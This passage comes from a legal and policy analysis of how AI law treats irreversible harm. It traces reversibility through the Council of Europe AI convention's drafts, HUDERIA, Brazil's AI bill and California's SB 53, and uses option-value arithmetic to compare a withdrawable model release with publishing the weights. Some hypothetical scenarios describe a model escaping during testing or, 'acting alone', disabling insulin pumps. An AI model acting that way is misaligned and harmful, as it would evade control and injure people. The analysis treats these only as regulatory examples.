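The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty does mention reversibility. It describes the duration and reversibility of impacts as "also very important in the artificial intelligence context" and says that risk assessments should take them into account. Reversibility therefore helps grade a risk that someone is already assessing, but no duty begins or ends because a harm is permanent. The report also states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, although it may help readers understand it.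 A government that ignored reversibility would go against the report's advice but probably would not breach Article 16.

The convention would also affect the companies that build frontier models fairly indirectly. Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or to address the risks from their AI in other ways. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model that escaped during a test might come under that exception, but a state would have to decide that the test could cause such interference.

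### How reversibility left the treaty text

The binding text nearly included reversibility. In December 2021, the preparatory committee listed the "potential reversibility" of harm among more than a dozen elements that an impact assessment could include. The list appeared in a paper that the ministers' deputies took up as the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). The committee wanted the assessment model to be non-binding, but added that some of the elements might need to go into the treaty.

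The first two drafts did not include it. The chair of the negotiating committee proposed it in July 2023, in the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and it remained in the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that December. By then the whole article on risk management was in square brackets, which negotiators use for wording they have not settled.

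| Version | Reversibility | Moratoria and bans |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory paper, December 2021 | A suggested element of impact assessments | States should be able to impose them where the risk is unacceptable |
| First draft, June 2022 | Absent | The same power, plus outright bans on social scoring and some biometric systems |
| Revised draft, January 2023 | Absent | States must provide for the possibility |
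| Drafts of July and December 2023 | Measures must take account of "severity, duration and reversibility" | States must set up mechanisms for them |
| Final text, May 2024 | Only in the explanatory report | States must "assess the need" for them |

The negotiators therefore removed reversibility between 18 December 2023 and 17 May 2024. The explanatory report's commentary on Article 16 gives no reason. Moving reversibility to a document with less legal force looks like a compromise, though nothing in the published drafts proves it. The negotiators may instead have wanted to make the wording consistent, since the December draft already used "severity and probability" in Article 1 and the final Article 16 repeats that pair. This seems less likely, because they could have added probability to the list without deleting anything.

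In its 2021 paper, the preparatory committee also considered the time and resources that impact assessments take. It proposed a short initial review for every system and a full assessment only where there were "clear and objective indications of relevant risks". This is a sensible way to spare a town library a full assessment of its chatbot. But it is nearly the opposite of precaution, because a system whose dangers scientists have barely studied may show no clear indications of risk and so never receive a full assessment.

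### Moratoria and bans

The negotiators also weakened the provision on bans. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) would have prohibited some uses, including public authorities' use of biometrics to infer people's emotions. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required only that states be able to impose a moratorium or ban. The final Article 16(4) requires each state to assess whether it needs such a measure for uses it considers "incompatible with the respect for human rights", democracy or the rule of law.

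Article 16(4) makes a moratorium depend on a government's judgement that a use is incompatible with certain values. A moratorium resembles a precautionary measure because it stops an activity while people find out more, but the article has no rule for whether to restrict or allow a use when scientists disagree about whether it is harmful.

According to the explanatory report, states should consider a ban only for an unacceptable risk, and may first examine whether a milder measure would reduce it. They should also review bans regularly for "possible reversal" once the risk has fallen. Reversibility here applies to the ban rather than to the damage, as it did to the temporary restrictions in *Gowan*.

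### HUDERIA: reversibility as part of severity

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing the effects of an AI system on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The organisation's ministers approved it in February 2025 and supporting checklists a year later, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page. Governments and companies can use all, part or none of the method, and it is not meant as an aid to interpreting the convention.

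The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) gives reversibility a larger role than the treaty does. It divides severity into three components: scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long) and reversibility (how far those people could be restored to their earlier situation). Probability is a separate variable. Permanence therefore counts as part of severity, a question that the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice leave open.

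Suppose a ministry wants an AI model to decide how many hours of home care each of 100,000 disabled people receives. In a trial, the model wrongly cut the hours of 2 people in every 100. An assessment under HUDERIA might go like this:

- **Scale.** Most of those affected would miss some meals or baths. The gravest harm would be to people who cannot get out of bed alone.
- **Scope.** About 2,000 people would wrongly lose hours, for the three months that an appeal takes. People who live alone may be more exposed, if the model learned from records that understate their needs.
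- **Reversibility.** The ministry can restore the hours. A woman whose son lives next door may be no worse off by the summer. A man who fell while alone and broke his hip may never walk properly again.
- **Probability.** The trial gives a decent estimate of the wrongful cuts, but only a rough one of the falls.

HUDERIA tells assessors to consider the age, social position and circumstances of the people affected, because a mistake that is reversible for one person can be irreversible for another. This approach makes finer distinctions than the reversibility criterion in Article 7 of the AI Act, which treats every adverse impact on health or rights as hard to reverse.

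HUDERIA has no formula for combining the four variables. The ministry could use a points system, a matrix or a set of rules, and give reversibility as much or as little weight as it liked. Under the method, reversibility affects what to do first in one case, when a delay would make the harm harder to undo. The ministry would then check on the people who live alone before it corrected anyone else's hours.

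HUDERIA is weaker on uncertainty. It is slightly precautionary, because an assessor can rely on qualitative judgement and can treat a feature of the system as a risk factor if it is correlated with harm, without proof that it causes the harm. But probability generally depends on how much information there is that the risk "is likely to materialise", so a ministry that had skipped the trial might rate the falls as unlikely because it had less information. An assessor can stop early if the impacts seem unlikely, so the process could end because of a lack of information, which Principle 15 would forbid using as an excuse.

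### Precaution and irreversibility in Brazil's original bill

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Brazil's AI bill in the Senate in 2023. Item XI in the original text's list of principles is "prevention, precaution and mitigation of systemic risks" from intentional or unintentional uses of AI, or from its unforeseen effects (Senado Federal, *PL 2338/2023*, 2023).

Like environmental law, the bill treats prevention and precaution as separate ideas. The reference to unforeseen effects partly answers Peel's objection to *Telstra*, because it covers effects that no scientist has predicted. But item XI only states a value and does not by itself require a developer to do anything. Unlike the AI Act, the bill also does not tie "systemic risks" to the most capable models.

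Irreversibility did trigger duties elsewhere in the bill. The law firm Campos Thomaz (2023) wrote in a memorandum that the bill would require a high degree of human involvement where an AI system's decisions had a potentially irreversible impact or could endanger life or physical integrity. As in the Rio Declaration, either condition is enough. If software recommended amputating a patient's foot, a doctor would have to take a real part in the decision, even if the operation was quite safe.

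That duty suits decisions about individuals better than it suits the dangers people associate with frontier models. A chatbot that helps someone make a virus makes no decision about the eventual victims, and the theft of a model's weights isn't a decision by the model.

Irreversibility alone could also have put a use of AI on the high-risk list. Article 18 of the original bill let the regulator add a use that met any one of several criteria, including that its harmful results might be irreversible or difficult to reverse.

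The rule most like Principle 15 was in Article 24, on impact assessments, which invoked the precautionary principle by name. If a system might have impacts that were irreversible or hard to reverse, the assessment had to consider even incipient, incomplete or speculative evidence. Suppose a company is developing an AI tutor for five-year-olds, and one small study suggests that children who rely on such tutors never learn to read as well as others. The company would have to consider the study in its assessment. If the study had found that the children caught up by age seven, the company could more easily wait for better research.

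Article 24 therefore named precaution, used irreversibility as its trigger and specified what to do when the science was uncertain. The EU Code of Practice has similar elements but keeps them in separate passages. Unlike the Rio Declaration, Article 24 did not cover harm that was serious but reversible. It also required the company to consider weak evidence but, unlike Rio, did not stop it from then postponing every safeguard. Article 24 admitted "speculative" evidence, which fell below the minimum that EU judges set when they ruled out "mere conjecture". This lower standard is easier to defend because the evidence only had to go into an assessment, while in the EU cases it had to justify a ban.

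### From the Senate to the Chamber of Deputies

Brazil's Senate approved an amended AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the bill sorts AI systems into risk levels according to their impact on human life and fundamental rights, with specific rules for each level. Its summary does not mention reversibility, but a short news report could easily omit a secondary criterion.

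In August 2025 Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights organisations, asked the deputies to delete the words "with the purpose of" from a prohibition in Article 13 of the amended bill. It argued that the ban should depend on the harmful impact rather than the developer's intention, which is hard to prove. This matters particularly for irreversible harm, because a company that did permanent damage by accident would fall outside such a ban, however likely the accident had been. The coalition also wanted a complete ban on live biometric identification for policing in public places, and complained that the bill made exceptions without stating their level of risk or the safeguards that would apply.

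CGI.br, the committee that coordinates internet governance in Brazil, has set out its contributions to the bill in a technical note. The note describes separate criteria for small companies and for start-ups that develop the national technology industry, and simpler regimes for some research and public-interest projects. These concessions depend on who builds a system and why, so a start-up could qualify even if its product might do permanent harm, unless regulators wrote an exception into the criteria.

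## Whether a severity threshold can stand in for irreversibility

A law that counts deaths and dollars could still test for irreversibility by implication if most of the harms that reached its thresholds could not be undone. California's SB 53 is a good law to check because its thresholds are exact and New York's amended act uses the same vocabulary. SB 53's thresholds overlap with irreversible harm, but not closely enough to replace a separate test. They also don't cover the loss of a model's weights, which is probably the hardest event to undo.

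### Six events under both tests

The comparison below uses the thresholds in California's *SB 53* (2025), which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration protects only the environment, so the comparison assumes that a legislator has copied its "serious or irreversible damage" test into an AI law that also protects people and property.

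| Event | Large enough for SB 53? | Serious? | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice, with expert help from a model, releases an engineered virus that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chlorine attack planned with a model's expert help puts 60 people in hospital, and all of them recover | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model acting alone wrecks $1.2 billion of insured factory equipment, which the owners replace within a year | Yes | Yes | No |
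| A model acting alone shuts down insulin pumps, and 40 patients suffer permanent brain damage | No | Yes | Yes |
| A fungus engineered with a model's expert help wipes out a species of wild frog | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and have not used them yet | Not by itself | Depends on what the model can do | The loss of control is; any damage comes later |

The Rio Declaration's test covers the first five events because damage can be either serious or irreversible. SB 53 covers the virus, the chlorine and the factories, even though the chlorine victims recover and the factory owners replace their machines. It doesn't cover the brain-damaged patients or the frogs, although those losses are permanent.

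SB 53 counts serious injuries together with deaths, although many serious injuries heal. Its billion-dollar property damage threshold is an even worse match for irreversible harm, because people can rebuild most insured property, while irreplaceable things often have a low market price or none at all.

SB 53's severity thresholds imply a test of irreversibility for at most some of the disasters it lists. An engineered epidemic would pass the casualty threshold mainly through deaths, which are irreversible. A cyberattack would more often pass the dollar threshold first, and engineers can usually repair most of that damage.

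The stolen weights are harder to classify. SB 53's definition covers risks from a developer's "storage" of a model as well as from its use, so careless storage of a dangerous model can be a catastrophic risk before anybody steals it. But the developer still has to foresee a single incident above the thresholds. Suppose it expects thieves to use the model to attack twenty hospitals over a year and hurt three patients at each. No single attack would exceed the thresholds, although the developer couldn't get the stolen copies back after the first one.

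The Rio formula doesn't settle this case automatically either, because losing control of a file isn't yet damage to anyone. A judge who followed Preston would consider what harm the copies might do and whether anyone could manage or reverse it. Sixty patients hurt over a year could easily count as serious, since the formula has no minimum number of victims per incident. If the model were harmless, neither test would cover the theft.

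Much the same applies to weights that a developer publishes on purpose. SB 53's security duty covers only "unreleased model weights", so it ends once the developer publishes them. However, a developer can't excuse its new model's dangerous answers by pointing out that an older, downloadable model gives the same ones, because the act's exclusion for publicly accessible information applies only if the source is something "other than a foundation model".

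### What it is worth to be able to take a model back

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a way to value a decision that people can still reverse, and Claude Henry reached a similar result. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

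Averages leave out what the planner could learn by waiting. In its work on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD calls the value of that information quasi-option value. It arises when there is uncertainty, an irreversible decision and an opportunity to learn more.

Suppose a company has built a model that would bring benefits of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that the model would also do harm of 40 in each period. By the end of period one, the company knows whether the model is harmful, either from people using it or from further testing.

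| Choice | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release that the company can withdraw | 10 − (0.2 × 40) = 2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 10 |
| Release that it cannot withdraw | 10 − (0.2 × 40) = 2 | 10 − (0.2 × 40) = 2 | 4 |
| Wait, then release only if the model is safe | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |

If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can switch off a harmful model after period one. Period two then brings 10 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. If the company has published the weights, it can't switch the model off, so the harm may continue. The company should therefore release at once if it can withdraw the model (10 for releasing, 8 for waiting) and wait if it can't (4 for releasing, 8 for waiting), even though the benefits, the harm and the probability are the same in both cases.

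A planner who used averages would make Henry's mistake. The average yield is 2 per period, so releasing now seems worth 4 and releasing one period later only 2. But waiting is worth 8, and the extra 6 comes entirely from what the company learns.

If each unit in this example is worth $1 million, the model does at most $80 million of harm, only 8% of SB 53's threshold for property damage. Waiting is still the right choice if nobody can recall the model.

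The result assumes that whoever decides counts harm to other people in full, cares only about expected values and gives both periods equal weight. It also assumes that the learning produces a definite answer, and that withdrawal costs nothing and stops the harm at once. This last assumption is the least realistic for the worst dangers. An epidemic, for example, would continue after the company switched off the model that helped to start it. Withdrawing the release would then gain nothing, so a release that the company can withdraw would also be worth only 4.

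With these figures, reversibility decides the question only if the chance of harm is between about 14% and 25%. Below that range the company should release the model even if it can never withdraw it, and above that range it should wait even if it could withdraw the model later. Larger harms lower the range. For a harm of 4,000 per period, it would run from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 400. When experts' estimates of the chance differ by a factor of a thousand, nobody can say whether a model falls below, within or above the range. The calculation therefore explains why irreversibility matters, but it doesn't remove the need for a rule about uncertainty.

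#### If waiting teaches nothing

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. For AI, the equivalent assumption is that testers can discover a danger without a release. If only real use reveals the danger, the company learns nothing by waiting, and waiting is worth just 2. Publishing the weights at once would then be better than waiting, though running the model on the company's own servers would be better than either.

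Imperfect tests can justify a delay. Suppose they never flag a safe model as harmful but miss some harmful ones. Waiting is then worth 2 plus 6 times the share of harmful models that the tests catch, which is more than 4 if they catch over a third. This is a fairly low bar, but someone who wants a delay should have to show that the tests meet it, because another six months of the same weak tests would not help.

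A small trial can also provide the information. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a business that can deploy AI fully, pay for a pilot or wait. If it waits, it stays flexible but learns nothing about using AI in its own organisation. A developer faces a similar choice, and could give a tenth of its users access through its own servers. If the benefits and harm shrink in proportion, period one is worth 0.2 and the whole plan 8.2, slightly better than waiting. The trial works even if the danger can be discovered only through use.

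*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also cites a warning that a staged decision is a real option only if the possible loss is limited and a meaningful decision remains for later. Access through a company's servers can meet both conditions. Sending the weights to a small first group of users probably doesn't, because any of them could share the file with everyone else.

The 1974 result holds for all-or-nothing decisions like the one in the table, but later economists found that irreversibility doesn't always favour delay when people can choose how much to commit.

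### Sunstein's two versions and his objections

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, bases an "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle" on option value. When regulators don't know how large or how likely an irreversible loss is, they should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it. They should "act, then learn", whereas people usually respond to doubt by learning before they act. In the worked case, a regulator who delayed publication of the weights would give up an expected 2 in period one to keep the choice open.

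Option value doesn't explain everything people mean by irreversible harm. Sunstein thinks it fits climate change well, but for the extinction of a species he prefers the idea that some losses are different in kind from a loss of money. That idea explains why it seems wrong to value a frog species at zero, but a regulator can't use it to work out how much to spend.

In his 2006 article, Sunstein defended the catastrophic version, which calls for special precautions against worst cases, on separate grounds. He argued that people neglect huge but improbable losses, that politicians put off costly measures whose benefits come much later, and that regulators sometimes cannot assign probabilities. SB 53's thresholds fit this version much better than the irreversible one because they depend on the size of a harm, regardless of whether it is permanent.

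Sunstein is also one of the best-known critics of broad precaution. His point that every loss is in a sense irreversible counts against waiting as well, because a developer that waits six months permanently loses six months of sales, and its customers lose six months of use.

In the worked case, waiting forfeits the whole benefit of period one, and the calculation treats that loss as permanent. Waiting is still the better choice because the company can act in period two on what it has learned, which it can't do after publishing the weights. This suggests that a useful test would be whether an action removes later choices.

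Sunstein's other objection, developed in *Laws of Fear*, is that precautions create their own risks, such as when a review delays a treatment. The OECD likewise notes that a policy's costs, like the damage it prevents, can be irreversible. This objection can be decisive. Suppose the model in the example could help doctors in an outbreak that has already begun, raising its benefits in period one from 10 to 15. Publishing the weights would then be worth 9, while waiting would still be worth 8.

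One reply is to limit precaution to low-cost measures, as Rio partly does by requiring them to be cost-effective. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses such a rule for AI systems that might be able to suffer. Under this rule, people should take steps to protect a system above a certain probability of sentience, but only relatively low-cost ones. This limits the loss from a mistake. But nobody can confidently say whether a given system is above or below the threshold. A legislator who made precaution depend on a set probability of catastrophe would have the same problem.

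*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle to AI through international law. It argues that the existential threat from AI could in theory require precautionary regulation because the scientific debate is unsettled, and it criticises opponents of regulation for using that uncertainty to ignore calls for action. That is a fair reply to those opponents, but it doesn't answer Sunstein's concern that regulation itself might do harm.

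*Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, published by the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, argues against Sunstein's side by citing his acknowledgment that cost-benefit analysis might not be appropriate for irreversible losses. This concession applies more to the extinction of a species than to a decision about releasing a model, where people can at least roughly compare most of the gains and losses.

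### American lawmakers have written the test before

The word "irreversible" has been in American environmental law for over fifty years. *The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (U.S. Congress, 1970), or NEPA, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before major actions that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources". Congress added the word "Federal" in 2023. According to a commentary co-written by Spies, agencies previously had to identify all such commitments of resources.

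The clause requires an agency to disclose an irreversible commitment but doesn't forbid it. SB 53's transparency reports work similarly, so a similar clause would have fit easily into SB 53.

Under NEPA, an agency that doesn't know whether an effect is significant must normally prepare an environmental assessment, which is shorter than a full environmental impact statement. It has to commission new research only if the research is essential to a reasoned choice and wouldn't take unreasonable time or money. According to Sunstein, courts have insisted that agencies prepare their full statements early enough to consider the effects before making irretrievable commitments. For a frontier model, the equivalent would be to consider the effects before publishing the weights.

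Similarly, the California Code's *Public Resources Code Section 21100* (2025) requires an environmental impact report to include a separate section on any significant effect that "would be irreversible if the project is implemented". The California Code of Regulations' *Consideration and Discussion of Significant Environmental Impacts* (2024) gives examples, including the use of non-renewable resources, accidents that do irreversible damage, and a highway into a previously inaccessible area, which generally commits future generations to similar uses. Published model weights are a bit like that highway, since other people will build on them whatever the developer later decides.

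California's *Public Resources Code Section 21100.1* (2026) limits this requirement to reports on public plans, policies and ordinances, on certain decisions about local government boundaries, and on projects that also need a federal statement. This can lead to odd results, as when San Diego County's *Significant Irreversible Environmental Changes Resultant from Project Implementation*, a chapter in a report on a proposed sand mine, concludes that the requirement doesn't apply to the mine.

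San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, adopted the Rio formula. Its ordinance, which Sunstein quotes, covers "threats of serious or irreversible damage to people or nature".

Judges use a related idea when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an activity until the court has decided the case. The claimant has to show a threat of irreparable harm, which roughly means harm that a later payment could not compensate for. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training off southern California. They argued that the sound could cause permanent hearing loss in marine mammals, of which at least 37 species live in the area. The Navy replied that nobody had documented an injury there from its sonar in 40 years.

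The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called this standard too lenient and required the harm to be likely. It then held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any such harm. Justice Ginsburg dissented, preferring a sliding scale that would let a claimant with a very strong legal case succeed on a lower likelihood of harm.

Someone who wanted to stop a company from publishing a model's weights would struggle to win an injunction under the majority's rule. In the worked case the chance of harm is 20%, which few judges would call likely, even though waiting is worth twice as much as publishing. The rule therefore includes something close to Rio's concern with irreversibility but treats doubt in nearly the opposite way. Oddly, the Court did use precautionary reasoning on behalf of the Navy, saying that it need not wait until it could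 no longer train enough forces before asking a court to lift the restrictions, because "by then it may be too late".

The injunction cases also show why a dollar threshold is a poor substitute for irreversibility. Courts usually regard a loss as reparable if money can compensate for it. Losing the $1.2 billion of factory equipment would count under SB 53, but the owners might well fail to get an injunction to prevent it.

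### Why a legislator might still prefer numbers

The best argument for numerical thresholds is certainty. After a disaster, a court can count the casualties, whereas a test of irreversibility can lead to a long argument about how much time and money is "extraordinary". Numerical thresholds also exclude trivial permanent losses, such as deleted holiday photos, and limit how far an official can stretch the law.

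Under SB 53, ease of proof matters to some extent. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers, it must aim for definitions that people can apply early and simply, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria concern which companies the act covers, but they are sensible for any trigger.

The thresholds for harm meet those criteria only after a disaster. Most duties in SB 53 apply earlier, when a developer has to predict whether an incident that has never happened would hurt 40 people or 60. No method is that precise, so the exact number makes the law look more certain than it is. The choice of number is also rather arbitrary. The legislature cut the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 while considering the bill, and a reader of the act can't tell why 50 is better.

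A test of whether the developer can withdraw its model would work better before release. The company knows whether it plans to publish the weights or keep them on its own servers, and outsiders can later check which it did. Predicting whether a harm would be irreversible is much harder, but a legislator who wanted a simple trigger could leave that question out. Theft would remain a problem, since a company that never planned to publish its weights can still lose control of them.

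Publishing weights also has benefits, since outside researchers can study the model and small firms can adapt it without asking the developer. Option value supports a delay for testing rather than a ban on publication, and only if the tests are good enough for people to learn something from them.

A legislator could also combine the two tests, using a severity threshold to exclude minor dangers and adding a duty for any step the developer can't reverse. SB 53 already requires a transparency report for each new model that lists the languages it supports. The mildest version of the added duty would require the report to state whether the developer could withdraw the model.
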